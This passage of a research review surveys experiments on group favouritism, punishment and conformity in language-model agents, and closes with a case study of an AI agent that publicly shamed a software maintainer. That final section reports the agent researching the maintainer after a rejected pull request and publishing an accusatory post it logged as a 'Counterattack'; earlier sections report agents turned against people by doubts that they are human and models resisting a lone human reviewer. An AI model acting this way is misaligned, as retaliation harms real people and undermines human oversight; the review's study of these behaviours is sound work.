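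Chen's other criticism, that the study doesn't separate the label from the history, is stronger. Lee's agents saw a list of their trust scores on every turn, and in the main condition each score had a group label beside it. But Lee also ran a version that removed the labels from the list and showed only the groups of the agent and its current partner. Between 34% and 80% of the bias remained, so the label itself probably contributed a good deal. That would fit Chen's free version, because an agent doesn't have to give anything up to compliment another.

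Lee also ran a version in which each agent could cooperate or offer an alliance only twice in every ten of its turns. The average bias fell in all six models, although the older theory that competition causes hostility would predict a rise. The limit may have reduced the bias just by making agents replace trust-building actions with neutral ones, so the result is weak support for the idea that agents show less favouritism when it requires giving something up.

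The size of Lee's trust gap depends on the rules of the simulation. The models chose the actions, but the program set how much each action changed trust, and the differences accumulated over 500 turns. Lee acknowledges this and warns against applying the trust figures directly to real systems. The models were also small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Lee attributes their behaviour to human writing absorbed in training, but the experiment didn't vary the training text, whereas Hu and colleagues did by filtering political tweets. None of Chen's or Lee's groups included humans.

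Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Tribe*, tested whether group favouritism affects what agents accept as true. They gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B written characters and asked them questions from standard reasoning tests. Two peers, one with a similar character and one with a very different one, then argued for different wrong answers. Counting only cases in which the model had first answered correctly, the researchers subtracted the rate at which it switched to the dissimilar peer's answer from the rate at which it switched to the similar peer's.

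The models switched to the similar peer's answer more often than to the dissimilar peer's, and the gap widened as the difference in similarity between the two peers grew. Removing the character descriptions brought the gap close to zero. The models' accuracy improved much more when the similar peer was right than when the dissimilar peer was, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 largely ignored correct answers from the dissimilar peer. Of three prompts meant to reduce the bias, an instruction to judge arguments only on their logic worked best.

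These groups weren't minimal, because the peers differed in occupation, interests and personality. An agent playing a nurse might reasonably give more weight to another nurse on a medical question. The prompt also asked the model to play a character, and trusting people like oneself may be part of playing a person convincingly. The experiment shows that descriptions of identity can lead a model to abandon a correct answer, which matters in practice whatever the cause. It doesn't show how the models would treat an arbitrary group. It also can't test Chen's explanation, because the peers had no history with the agent.

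### Whether the models recognise the experiment

A model trained on accounts of Tajfel's experiment may favour its own group only because it is reproducing the expected result. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, made this objection to a different experiment, in which pairs of agents earned points for choosing the same letter and whole populations settled on one. They described the rules to fourteen models, ten times each, and asked whether the set-up was familiar. Most of the models identified it as a coordination game and repeating a successful choice as the best move. They argue that agents that reproduce published findings would look the same as agents that develop conventions on their own.

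Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), who ran the original experiment, answered in a *Reply* that recognising the game doesn't tell an agent which letter the population will choose. A small, determined minority could also overturn an established choice, so the agents must have been responding to what happened during play. A later paper, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026), reports that interaction can magnify or reverse individual models' biases, or create new ones, depending on the number of agents.

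That defence is weaker for minimal groups, because the famous experiment has a single expected result. Flint Ashery and colleagues concede a similar problem with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the split and leave both with nothing. In their informal tests, most models' answers cited the existing literature as the basis for their choices. The objection applies most strongly to the label effect in Chen's free version, because both the procedure and the outcome closely resemble Tajfel's.

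The prepared histories provide a better answer. A model reciting Tajfel's finding would favour its own group whatever the log contained, but Chen's agents favoured the other group when the log showed their own group doing so. Simple recitation therefore can't explain the history effect. The agents could still be drawing on other published knowledge, since textbooks also explain that people conform to their group and return favours. Barrie and Törnberg suggest inventing a completely new game, and they doubt that the problem can be solved without strict control over the training data, but Chen's experiment had neither a new game nor that control.

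The agents might also be continuing a pattern without drawing on any knowledge of psychology. If a log shows ten rounds in which Blue agents give most of their points to Gold agents, another such gift is the likely next entry. An agent that continues the pattern would conform without wanting anything for its group. Pattern continuation does not easily explain Opus 5.5's behaviour, because it mostly ignored the pattern that favoured its own side, even though both patterns were equally regular.

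## How agents punish members of their own group

Language-model agents punish members of their own group in some of the ways people do. They will often accept a loss to punish a member who cheats or contributes nothing, and they take into account whether the rest of the group condemns the offence. Punishment usually makes human groups more cooperative, but its effect on groups of agents depends on the model and the set-up. The option to punish lowered contributions to a common fund in several older models, but nearly always raised them in a test of current models.

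### One round of the public goods game

Much of the evidence comes from the public goods game. In the usual version, four players receive 20 tokens each and decide how many to put into a common pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each player, so a contributed token is worth 1.6 tokens to the group but only 0.4 to the player who gave it up. Each player earns 80 × 0.4 = 32 tokens if everyone contributes everything, and keeps 20 if nobody contributes.

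Suppose three players contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing. The pot holds 60 tokens and pays 24 to each player. The contributors end up with 24 tokens each and the free rider with 44. Compared with contributing everything, free riding gains the fourth player 12 tokens and costs each of the others 8.

In the second stage, players see what the others contributed and can pay 1 token to remove 3 from someone else. A player's earnings for the round are then

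20 − c + 0.4C − g − 3r

where c is the player's own contribution, C is the total in the pot, g is the number of punishment points the player hands out and r is the number the player receives. If each contributor assigns 2 points to the free rider, the contributors end up with 22 tokens and the free rider with 44 − 18 = 26. That is still more than they have, but it is less than the 32 tokens the free rider would have earned by contributing.

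Each contributor has a reason to leave the punishing to the others. If one of them does, that player keeps all 24 tokens and the free rider ends up with 32, the same as if they had contributed, so the punishment no longer deters. Punishing can still be worthwhile in any round except the last. If the free rider contributes everything in the next round, each of the others earns 8 more tokens, well above the 2 they spent on punishing.

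Players can also punish those who contribute, which is called antisocial punishment. If a free rider spends 2 tokens to punish a contributor who has 24, that contributor ends up with 18, less than each player would have had if nobody had contributed. The contributor then has a good reason to stop contributing.

### Choosing a group that can punish

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let agents choose whether to belong to a group that allows punishment. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joined a group with or without sanctions, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. The program multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among its members. In the group with sanctions, an agent could then pay 1 token either to give another member 1 token or to take 3 away.

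The design follows a 2006 experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, in which people increasingly moved to the group with sanctions even if they had first preferred the one without. About 93% chose it in the final rounds. DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B chose it at least 97% of the time. Llama's agents contributed 18.7 tokens on average, close to the human figure of 18.3.

But the agents relied less on punishment than people did to keep cooperation going. People handed out 1.66 punishments for every reward, whereas every model rewarded more than it punished, and GPT-4o hardly punished at all. Some of this difference may arise because the agents had few free-riders to punish. No agent running on DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini or Llama contributed 5 tokens or fewer, and the agents that free-rode most, those running on OpenAI's o1-mini, usually chose the group in which nobody could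 punish them. A reward also moves a token from one member to another, while a punishment destroys four tokens, so a model that considers the group's total earnings has a reason to prefer rewards.

o1-mini is a reasoning model, meaning that its developer trained it to work through a problem at length before answering. Its agents contributed only 5.4 tokens on average, and one explained that contributing nothing "allows me to maximize my own payoff". Other reasoning models did better. At its medium setting, o3-mini always chose the group with sanctions and contributed about 11 tokens. For two of the reasoning models, o1-preview and o3-mini at its high setting, the researchers could afford only a single run.

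All these models date from early 2025 or before. Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test on current models in *Bias Cascade*. They rebuilt 30 classic experiments as simulations, each with two or more versions that differed in a single feature, and checked whether that feature changed the outcome in the same direction as it had in people. They ran every experiment five times on each of eight models, including GLM-5.3, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Luna.

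One version of Gürerk's experiment compared agents that could choose their group with agents that could not. The difference was in the same direction as in humans in 45% of runs and in the opposite direction in 52.5%, so the experiment did not reproduce the human result. Zheng and colleagues tested rewards and punishment in separate games, so their results don't show which of the two a current model would choose.

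### Whether punishment raises contributions

The most detailed negative result is in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026), a working draft by an independent researcher. Teo ran the four-player game described above for ten rounds on six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an older family of open models from Alibaba. The table compares average contributions in the final round with and without the punishment stage. The last column shows how much the punishment a member received changed with each additional token they had contributed. A positive number means that high contributors received more punishment.

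| Players | Final round, no punishment | Final round, with punishment | Extra punishment per token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 9.78 | 9.53 | 0.07 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 12.99 | 10.79 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 11.45 | 9.12 | −0.01 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 15.56 | 13.59 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 12.47 | 10.29 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.25 |
| People | 3.0 | 15.2 | – |

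Punishment raised people's final contributions by about 12 tokens and lowered the models' by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. The human figure is a high standard for comparison, because punishment made no significant difference in five of the 16 cities that Herrmann and colleagues studied. Without punishment, people were contributing almost nothing by the last round, while models of every size still contributed at least 8 tokens, so there was less free riding among the models for punishment to correct.

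Three of the six model sizes punished high contributors more than low ones. Only the largest model clearly directed its punishment at low contributors. Teo treats this as a secondary finding that needs replication, because the pattern changed with model size and wording. The 7B model punished low contributors more in the first round, but high contributors more over all ten rounds.

Teo's agents showed little of the revenge that Herrmann and colleagues saw in people. The punishment an agent received in one round barely correlated with the punishment it handed out in the next (between −0.13 and 0.12). The 1.5B and 14B models already showed the antisocial pattern in the first round, before anyone had been punished, so revenge can't have started it.

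The experiment was a poor test of revenge, though. In the punishment prompts that Teo reproduces, an agent sees what everyone contributed in the current round but nothing about punishment it has received, so it could hardly take revenge for it. The reproduced contribution prompts don't mention punishment either. If the agents saw only that their earnings had fallen, they may not have known that contributing more would protect them, which would explain much of the missing effect. The program also counted any reply it couldn't read as zero punishment, so the agents may have punished more than it recorded.

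Teo also tested whether the agents were reacting to the word "punishment", using four versions of the prompt that described the same sanction as a deduction, a fee, points or punishment. Contributions were highest under "punishment" for the 1.5B, 14B and 32B models and lowest for the 7B model, so the word did not generally lower them. Teo concludes that the cost of the sanction lowered cooperation, whatever its name. The test can't show this, because Teo never varied the cost. The name also had a large, though inconsistent, effect. With the 14B model, final contributions were 10.70 tokens under "punishment" and 5.92 under "points", a gap twice as large as any difference the punishment stage made in the main comparison.

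A larger single-author preprint supports part of Teo's result. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, used the same payoffs with twelve open models that fit on one consumer graphics card. Nine produced enough data for a comparison. Final contributions fell in four of the nine when agents could punish, in one case by 53% of the endowment, or more than 10 tokens. Models that spent the most on punishment tended to have the largest falls (a rank correlation of −0.84 across eleven models). Two Qwen3 models never punished anyone, and their contributions did not change.

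The test on newer models gave the opposite result. In the four-player game that Zheng and colleagues ran for five rounds, the punishment option raised final contributions in 90% of the 40 runs and lowered them in none. On average, contributions were higher with punishment by about 7% of the endowment in the first round and about 35% in the last. In one run they describe in detail, contributions fell from 46% to zero without punishment, but with it they rose from 49% to 56% after an initial sanction and stayed there. Nobody punished again, so the threat seems to have been enough to sustain contributions.

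The models' capability may explain this difference, since the newer models may be better at working out what a sanction is for. But the amount of free riding also differed. In Bin Tareaf's game without punishment, seven of eleven models contributed more at the end than at the start, and four of the eleven finished at 97% or more of the endowment, so punishment could do little good there and some harm. In Zheng and colleagues' run, cooperation collapsed without punishment. Their agents also had varied personalities based on survey answers, which gave them more reason to behave differently from one another. Running old and new models with the same prompts could separate these explanations.

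The newer models may also have recognised the public goods game, a famous experiment. Most of them could predict the human results when asked directly. But when the researchers gave GLM-5.3 its own predictions before the simulations, its overall score did not improve significantly. Knowing what people do was evidently not enough to make the agents do it, although a game this famous could be an exception. Rewording one general instruction had a larger effect, moving GLM-5.3's net score across the 30 experiments between 0.22 and 0.59, on a scale from −1 (every run reversed the human direction) to 1 (every run matched it).

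Zheng and colleagues also tested milder ways to get members to cooperate. Letting agents reward contributors raised contributions in 72.5% of runs and lowered them in 25%, so it was less reliable than punishment. In another game, agents could either gossip about each other or only make private reports, and the group could temporarily exclude a member. Gossip promotes cooperation in people, and it did the same in 67.5% of runs but reduced cooperation in 30%.

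### A cheater in the group

In a public goods game, the players are a group only because they share a pot. Chen's experiments gave the agents labels and ten rounds of shared history before a member misbehaved. Chen then wrote several continuations of each agent's log for rounds 11 to 15. In one, someone catches a member of the agent's own group cheating. In others, the member wins a tournament, becomes rich or loses everything. In further versions, the same events happen to a member of the other group, or a member is mentioned only in passing.

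After the scandal, agents could give up 1 point to disavow the cheater publicly. On 14 of the 15 OpenAI models, 96–100% of agents did. Agents on gpt-4.1, o3, GPT-6 Astra and several GPT-5 models did not disavow a member who had merely lost, so at least these models distinguished a moral fault from bad luck and did not simply take any option Chen offered them.

Disavowal is a limited punishment. The agent gave up little by it, the cheater lost no points, and it had no effect on later decisions because each choice was a separate call to the model. On 14 models, the agents also gave the cheater about zero points, but they lost nothing by doing so, since they could keep whatever they didn't give away. Both reactions could show disapproval or be the expected next step in a familiar kind of story.

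The scandal changed how agents spoke about their group much more than how they treated it. Pride in the group fell on all 15 models, and on eight of them the share of agents who would volunteer their group membership fell from at least 94% to 29% or less. The shame lasted at least three rounds. But agents' favouritism towards uninvolved members changed by less than 1 point on 14 models. Chen's explanation is that one member's offence ruins that member's reputation but doesn't alter the agent's record of how the group usually behaves.

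Chen found no black sheep effect. Instead, several of the smaller and older models, and o3, were more lenient towards a cheater from their own group than towards an outsider who cheated, by 1 to 4.3 points. Chen does not explain how gaps this large are consistent with cheaters receiving almost nothing, so the size of the leniency is uncertain.

The agents may still show something like the effect under Abrams and colleagues' more careful version, which compares a deviant with well-behaved members of the same group. On gpt-4.1, the in-group member received about 6.9 points when nothing had happened and about zero after cheating. An outsider would usually have received fewer points to begin with, and because an allocation can't go below zero, it could lose fewer. That limit may therefore account for part of the effect.

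Agents responded differently depending on how the rest of the group treated the cheater. When the group publicly condemned the cheater, agents on the stronger models recovered most of their pride and had less need to disavow the cheater themselves, so the share who paid to do so fell from 100% to 67%. When the group excused the cheater, disavowal fell even further on three models, to 44% on gpt-4.1, 42% on gpt-4o and 8% on o3. These agents went along with the group, but on most of the models tested, agents also became less attached to it. An agent's willingness to punish is therefore weak evidence of its own standards unless one also knows what its group has said.

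Agents also partly forgave a cheater who shared the prize with the group. On gpt-5.6-terra, such a cheater received 5.6 points instead of none. Agents hardly changed how they treated the group's other members, even though they had all seen one of their own being generous.

### When the group turns on one of its own

In another set of continuations, two named members of the agent's own group target it for five rounds while the others go along with them. Chen asked agents to rate how strongly they identified with each group from 1 to 7, and subtracted the out-group rating from the in-group rating. The betrayal turned this difference from strongly positive to negative in all fifteen models, and 58–100% of the agents said they would leave.

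This time, agents on 12 of the 15 models gave far fewer points even to members who had not taken part in the mistreatment. They mostly kept 8 or 9 of their ten points and did not give more to outsiders instead. Agents may judge a group by how its members generally behave, which would explain the contrast with the cheating scandal, since here the bystanders had gone along with the mistreatment. Agents that only watched a fellow member being persecuted also became less attached to the group, by about half as much as the victim did.

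Chen then let agents in societies with three groups leave by giving up 3 of their 10 points. On 13 models, no agent chose to leave when nothing had happened. On 14 models, 92–100% of agents chose to leave after their own group betrayed them.

The offer also showed that agents' statements could be misleading. When another group did the persecuting, no agent on gpt-4.1 or GPT-6 Astra said it would leave its own group, but all of them paid to leave when they could. Across the models, most of those who left joined the neutral third group. Even among agents that nobody had mistreated, 24–80% left when the third group had a standing invitation.

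The next round had four versions, to test what would repair the damage. In the first, nothing happened. In the second, the two perpetrators apologised. In the third, they returned the points, and in the fourth, the rest of the group publicly reprimanded them. The table shows the agents' attachment to their group fifteen rounds after the betrayal ended, on a scale from −6 to 6.

| Model | Nothing | Apology | Repayment | Reprimand by the group |
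|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | −2.1 | −0.9 | −0.9 | 0.3 |
| gpt-5.2 | −2.4 | −0.9 | −1.0 | 0.1 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | −1.3 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| gpt-5.6-sol | 0.1 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | −3.2 | −2.1 | −2.0 | −0.9 |
| o4-mini | 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 3.4 |

The reprimand worked best on 14 of the 15 models. Agents' allocations also recovered most after a reprimand, followed by repayment and then an apology. On gpt-5.6-terra, favouritism towards the in-group ended at 2.3 points when nothing happened, 6.1 after an apology, 6.9 after repayment and 9.3 after a reprimand. The strong models still gave the perpetrators themselves almost nothing in all four cases.

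Chen reads this as further evidence that agents respond to the group's norms, which a reprimand states publicly. A simpler explanation is that a reprimand gives the agent allies in a group where it had none. An apology changes the behaviour of two members, whereas a reprimand changes the behaviour of the bystanders, who had been part of the betrayal. A version in which the bystanders comfort the victim without criticising anyone could help separate these explanations. Chen ran the four versions in separate sets of societies, six per model, so small differences between them mean little.

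### How the Claude models differed

Chen repeated the betrayal test and a reduced form of the scandal test on three Claude models, and most of the pattern held. Betrayal turned the agents' attachment negative on all three, and a reprimand repaired it. A scandal lowered the agents' pride without changing how they treated the rest of the group, and condemnation by the group restored their pride.

The models differed in whether their agents would pay to disavow the cheater. All agents on Claude Haiku 4.5 paid, compared with only 12% on Sonnet 5.5 and none on Opus 5.5. A capable model that reports shame therefore won't necessarily pay to denounce a member. Chen does not test why. Anthropic's training may have made the two larger models less likely to denounce anyone, or they may have declined to pay because disavowal had no effect. An experiment in which disavowal protected other members from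 the cheater would help distinguish these explanations.

### Which human patterns appear

The agents resemble people most in their reactions to a known offender. They cut ties with the offender, often pay to show their distance, and respond less harshly when the group has already condemned the act. This pattern recurs across many models, but the evidence comes from one preprint by a single author, and the agents could only choose from responses the experimenter supplied, so none of them had to come up with the idea of punishing someone.

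The evidence that agents can use punishment to sustain cooperation is promising for current models and poor for older ones. Some models also punish antisocially, but without the link to revenge found in people, though no experiment here gave agents a fair opportunity to take revenge. In Chen's experiment on changing groups, the remaining members did not punish deserters on any of the models, whereas people who leave a group often face anger from those who stay.

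## When the other group is human

The groups in Chen's and Lee's experiments contained only agents. An agent that favours Blue over Gold might also favour AI systems over people, which would matter more now that companies use models to answer customers and screen job applications. So far there is little evidence that agents do this. In the most direct experiment, agents stopped favouring their own side once they were told that the other side was human. Models follow a majority of AI systems slightly more readily than an unlabelled majority, and they often prefer text that a model wrote, but loyalty to AI isn't needed to explain either result.

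### Sharing points with people

*When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) adapted Tajfel's experiment for 64 agents playing students at the same school. All the agents ran on gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. In one version, the researchers split the agents at random into two equal groups. In the other, all 64 agents formed one group, and the researchers told them that the other group was entirely human, though no people took part.

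For each choice, an agent picked one of 13 columns in a table. The column set the points for two other participants, and the agent received nothing. These are five columns from one of the tables:

| Recipient | Column 1 | Column 4 | Column 7 | Column 10 | Column 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-group member | 18 | 15 | 12 | 9 | 7 |
| Outsider | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 | 18 |

In this table, column 7 treats both recipients equally, and lower-numbered columns favour the in-group. The outsider loses one point for each extra point the in-group member gets. In a second table the outsider loses two. Column 1 of that table gives the in-group member 12 points and takes 21 from the outsider, while column 7 leaves both at zero. In a third table the outsider loses only half a point for each point the in-group member gets.

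The researchers also had agents choose between two members of their own group, or between two outsiders, and those choices averaged close to column 7. The next table shows the average column chosen when one recipient came from each group. Its last column covers agents whom the researchers had led to doubt that the people were real, and it gives a range because they raised this doubt in several ways.

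| Outsider's loss per point gained | Other group: agents | Other group: humans | Humans, but the agent doubts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 4.67 | 6.73 | 6.02 to 6.53 |
| 1 point | 4.17 | 6.72 | 2.88 to 6.38 |
| ½ point | 2.84 | 6.95 | 2.22 to 6.16 |

When the other group was made up of agents, the average choice in the one-for-one table was close to column 4, which gives the in-group member 15 points and the outsider 9. Agents favoured their own side even in the table where the outsider lost two points for every point the in-group member gained. When the other group was human, the agents' choices did not differ significantly from those they made between two members of the same group.

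The favouritism returned when agents doubted that the people were real, with shifts ranging from about half a column to almost five. Wang and colleagues conclude that someone with access to an agent could turn it against people by manipulating its beliefs about who is human, though a simple safeguard largely prevented this in their test.

This is weaker evidence of bias against humans than the paper's title suggests. An agent that believes the recipients are simulated isn't knowingly disadvantaging a person, and in this experiment the recipients were simulated. There is still a risk, because a real person whom an agent mistook for a program would lose out. But the researchers deliberately created the doubt in every case, so their results don't show how often agents in ordinary use would doubt that a real person is human.

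It is also unclear whether these agents treated AI systems as their own group. The prompts that Wang and colleagues print call the participants students and identify the groups by letter. One agent gave its own side 19 points and took 14 from an outsider, and its stated reason was to support a classmate in Group A. The agents also gave up nothing by favouring their side, and Chen found the largest label effects in that situation.

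### Believing an AI majority

Group membership can also affect whose answers a model adopts. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people compared the lengths of lines after several actors had all given the same wrong answer, and they repeated that answer about 32% of the time. In a 1990 version by Abrams, Wetherell and colleagues, participants repeated the wrong answer 58% of the time when the actors belonged to their own group and 8% of the time when the actors belonged to another.

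Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, ran a similar test on 12 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The nine tasks included science questions, logic puzzles and a text version of Asch's line-comparison task. Each model first answered a question alone. If it was right, it saw the question again in a new conversation, after seven other participants had all given the same wrong answer. The researchers wrote those answers and counted how often the model switched to the majority's answer.

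When the participants had no labels, models did this 13.3% of the time. The researchers then labelled every participant and told the model which group it belonged to. In the AI and human condition, for example, they told the model that it was an AI assistant and that the others were either AI assistants or people.

| Groups | Majority from the model's own group | Majority from the other group |
|---|---|---|
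| Blue and Green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI and human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Model's own family and GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% |

Models followed an AI majority significantly more than an unlabelled one. They followed a human majority slightly less, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Green and GPT majorities lost much of their influence.

Soffer and colleagues emphasise that the boundary between AI and humans produced the strongest in-group favouritism. But its lead is only about one percentage point, and it shrinks without one small Llama model that behaved unlike the rest. The gap between the two columns of the table is smallest for AI and humans, at 5.6 points, compared with 12.2 for Blue and Green, so the models' trust differed more between two meaningless colours than between AI and humans.

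Soffer and colleagues offer two explanations for why models didn't discount human majorities. Developers train models to take human input seriously, which may cancel the distrust they otherwise show towards outsiders. Alternatively, models may assume that unlabelled participants in a study are human. The label "human participant" would then add no information, so a human majority would have about the same influence as an unlabelled one. This explanation is simpler because it doesn't need a special rule about people, and researchers could check it by asking the models who the unlabelled participants are.

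The extra trust in AI majorities may have an equally ordinary cause, if models treat the AI label as a sign that participants will do well on exam questions. Models do respond to signs of competence even when they have no group of their own. When Soffer and colleagues described the participants as safety-aligned systems and gave the model no description of itself, it followed a wrong majority 19.6% of the time, compared with 6.2% when the participants were described as unaligned. But competence can't explain the whole pattern, because there is no reason for Blue participants to be better at logic than Green ones.

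A lone human who gave the right answer didn't make models less likely to follow a wrong majority. Models followed six AI participants with a wrong answer 20.0% of the time when the seventh was a human who disagreed, compared with 17.4% when all seven were AI and agreed. One correct Green participant among Blue ones raised the rate more, from 16.4% to 22.5%. Soffer and colleagues warn that models could similarly resist a human reviewer who objects after several AI reviewers have approved a change.

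Most of this effect disappeared when the researchers asked the models to explain their reasoning before answering. Models then followed an unlabelled majority 6.7% of the time, an AI majority 8.1% and a human majority 7.4%, and neither label made a significant difference. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and many current systems reason before they answer, so the effect may be small in them. But developers who turn reasoning off to save money could bring the effect back.

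### A preference for model-written text

Models also tend to choose items described by a model over items described by a human. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five models write their own versions. The same five models then compared one human-written and one model-written description at a time, and chose which product to recommend, which paper to include in a literature review or which film to buy. They saw every pair in both orders and were not told who had written each description.

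The models chose the product with GPT-4's description 89% of the time, while human judges did so 36% of the time. For papers the figures were 78% and 61%, and for films 70% and 58%. Laurito and colleagues reason that if the model-written descriptions were just better, people would prefer them as often as the models do, so they interpret the gap between models and humans as bias. The human judges were only 13 research assistants, six for each type of item, and the researchers call this part of the study preliminary. The gap for films disappeared when the older GPT-3.5 wrote the descriptions.

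Laurito and colleagues describe the result as potential discrimination against humans as a class. The cause may matter little to a person whose product isn't recommended, but preferring a familiar style is different from being loyal to a group. An agent with only a stylistic preference would choose a person's text just as readily if that person wrote like a model. Group loyalty would lead it to favour the same text more when told that an AI had written it. Laurito and colleagues gave the models no information about authorship, so their experiment can't separate the two. They also suggest that models may be reacting to signs of a disadvantaged background in some of the human writing, which would be a more familiar kind of social bias.

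Familiarity is a plausible cause, since training leads a model to assign higher probability to typical text. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) cites work by Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri in which models acting as judges gave higher scores to text that was more predictable to them, regardless of who wrote it.

Żatuchin also reanalysed Laurito's data to see whether models favoured their own writing over that of other models. The analysis used the equation

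yᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + γ[i = j] + eᵢⱼ

where yᵢⱼ is how often model j chose model i's text over the human one, μ is the overall average, aᵢ is the general appeal of model i's writing, bⱼ is model j's general liking for model-written text, and eᵢⱼ is noise. The term [i = j] is 1 when a model judges its own text and 0 otherwise, so γ measures any extra preference for its own work. It came out at 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. All five models liked GPT-4's product descriptions, choosing them between 77% and 95% of the time.

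Żatuchin is the sole author and runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, though the calculation uses public data. Findings from other studies differ on how models treat their own writing. Xu, Li and Jiang, in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, studied models that screen job applications. TRAILS's *AI Hiring Tools May Favor Their Own Work, UMD Study Finds* reports that such models may prefer résumés written by the same model over those written by people or competing systems. In a test of 20 models that Żatuchin cites, eight favoured their own answers over others of equal quality and nine marked their own down.

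In Laurito's experiment, a shared taste for model-written text rules out a strong loyalty to one's own model, but it could also reflect loyalty to AI in general. Testing for that requires keeping the text the same and changing the author's name. Haverals and Martin (2025) did this in *The human-authorship halo*, using Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which tells one trivial story in 99 ways. They showed people and 13 models Queneau's version of a style beside GPT-4's attempt and asked which matched the style better.

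Without labels, the models chose GPT-4's passage 49.4% of the time. They chose it 29.8% of the time with correct labels and 64.1% with the labels swapped, so that GPT-4's work appeared under Queneau's name. People reacted in the same direction but less strongly, choosing GPT-4's passage 47.8% of the time under correct labels and 61.5% under swapped ones. The models behaved much the same when the labels read only "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", so Queneau's fame doesn't explain their reaction. In a second experiment, 14 models judged one another's writing and marked down work labelled as AI, whichever model had produced it.

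This is the reverse of group loyalty. Haverals and Martin suggest that the models absorbed a common human prejudice against machine-made art. The same idea could reconcile their results with those of Soffer and colleagues. People often expect computers to be good at exam questions and bad at literature. If models have learned those expectations, an AI label should help an exam answer and hurt a literary text, as the two studies found. No one has yet tested both kinds of task on the same models.

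### Whether a norm protects people

Wang and colleagues explain their results by proposing that agents learn two separate habits. One is favouring their own side, which they learn from human writing. The other is a norm of care towards humans, which restrains that favouritism whenever the agents believe a person is present. The first part of the explanation is well supported, since Hu and colleagues could strengthen or weaken a model's bias by changing its training text. The norm of care fits Wang's results, but the experiment didn't isolate it.

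The main gap is that "human" was the only meaningful description any group received, so the agents may have become fair simply because they knew something real about the outsiders. Describing the outsiders as nurses or as rival companies' chatbots might have had the same effect. The version with two lettered groups also resembles Tajfel's experiment much more closely, so the agents may have recognised the experiment and its expected result only in that version.

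The return of the bias is a problem for Wang's explanation too. If doubt merely switched off a norm that protects humans, agents should have treated the supposed humans as they treated other agents. Under the strongest doubt, they were harsher to the supposed humans than to other agents in two of the three tables and much milder in the third. An agent that thinks nobody real is affected also has less reason to be fair, whether or not it has learned a norm about people.

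Mixed groups would give a clearer answer. Researchers could place an agent in a group of people and AI systems, set it against another group with the same mix, and have it divide points between a human in its own group and an AI in the other. Favouring the human would fit either ordinary group bias or care for people, but favouring the AI would be hard to explain without some loyalty to AI.

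## The agent that publicly shamed a software maintainer

In February 2026, a volunteer software maintainer named Scott Shambaugh turned down code from an agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice against AI. The agents in the experiments described so far chose from options a researcher supplied, but this one was working on the open internet and named a real person. It apologised within two days, and its anonymous operator later said nobody had told it to attack anyone. Outsiders can't check that claim, but the agent left a detailed public record of what it did.

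### A routine rejection

Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, a chart-drawing library for the programming language Python. People download it about 130 million times a month. Anyone can propose a change to its code by opening a pull request on GitHub, the website that hosts the project, and a maintainer then accepts or closes the request. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the first of his four posts on the incident, Shambaugh explains that coding agents had brought a surge of poor contributions. The project therefore required every change to come with a human who could show that they understood it.

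The agent's pull request replaced a slow way of stacking columns of numbers with a faster one. The agent measured a 36% drop in running time, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. Shambaugh had found this improvement earlier. He later wrote that describing and measuring it took him longer than making the change would have, but he left it undone so that a new programmer could learn by doing it.

*AI bot seemingly shames developer for rejected pull request*, a press report reposted on SoylentNews, dates the rejection to Tuesday (10 February). Shambaugh closed the pull request, noting briefly that the agent's website identified it as an AI agent and that the task was for human contributors. About 30 minutes later, according to DeepakNess's *OpenClaw bot shames a matplotlib maintainer*, the agent replied in the same thread with a link to an article on its blog titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: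 The Scott Shambaugh Story".

In a second post, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), dated 11 February, the agent reported looking up Shambaugh's profile and past contributions, writing the article, uploading it and linking to it from the closed request. The first link was wrong, so the agent deleted its comment and posted it again. It put the writing, uploading and linking under the heading "Counterattack" and listed lessons such as "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back". It planned to watch for Shambaugh's response, consider appealing to the other maintainers and record future incidents to support a case for "AI contributor rights".

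Most of this second post is an ordinary work log, with notes on file paths and commands. The operator had told the agent to blog often about its work, which may explain why it documented an attack on a person the way it would document a code change.

### How the accusation was put together

Financial Express' *It got rejected. Then it wrote a hit piece* compares the article to an online call-out post, in which someone publicly accuses a named person of wrongdoing. The table lists the article's main moves beside those of an invented post by a writer whose story a magazine editor rejected.

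| Move | The agent's article | Invented post by the writer |
|---|---|---|
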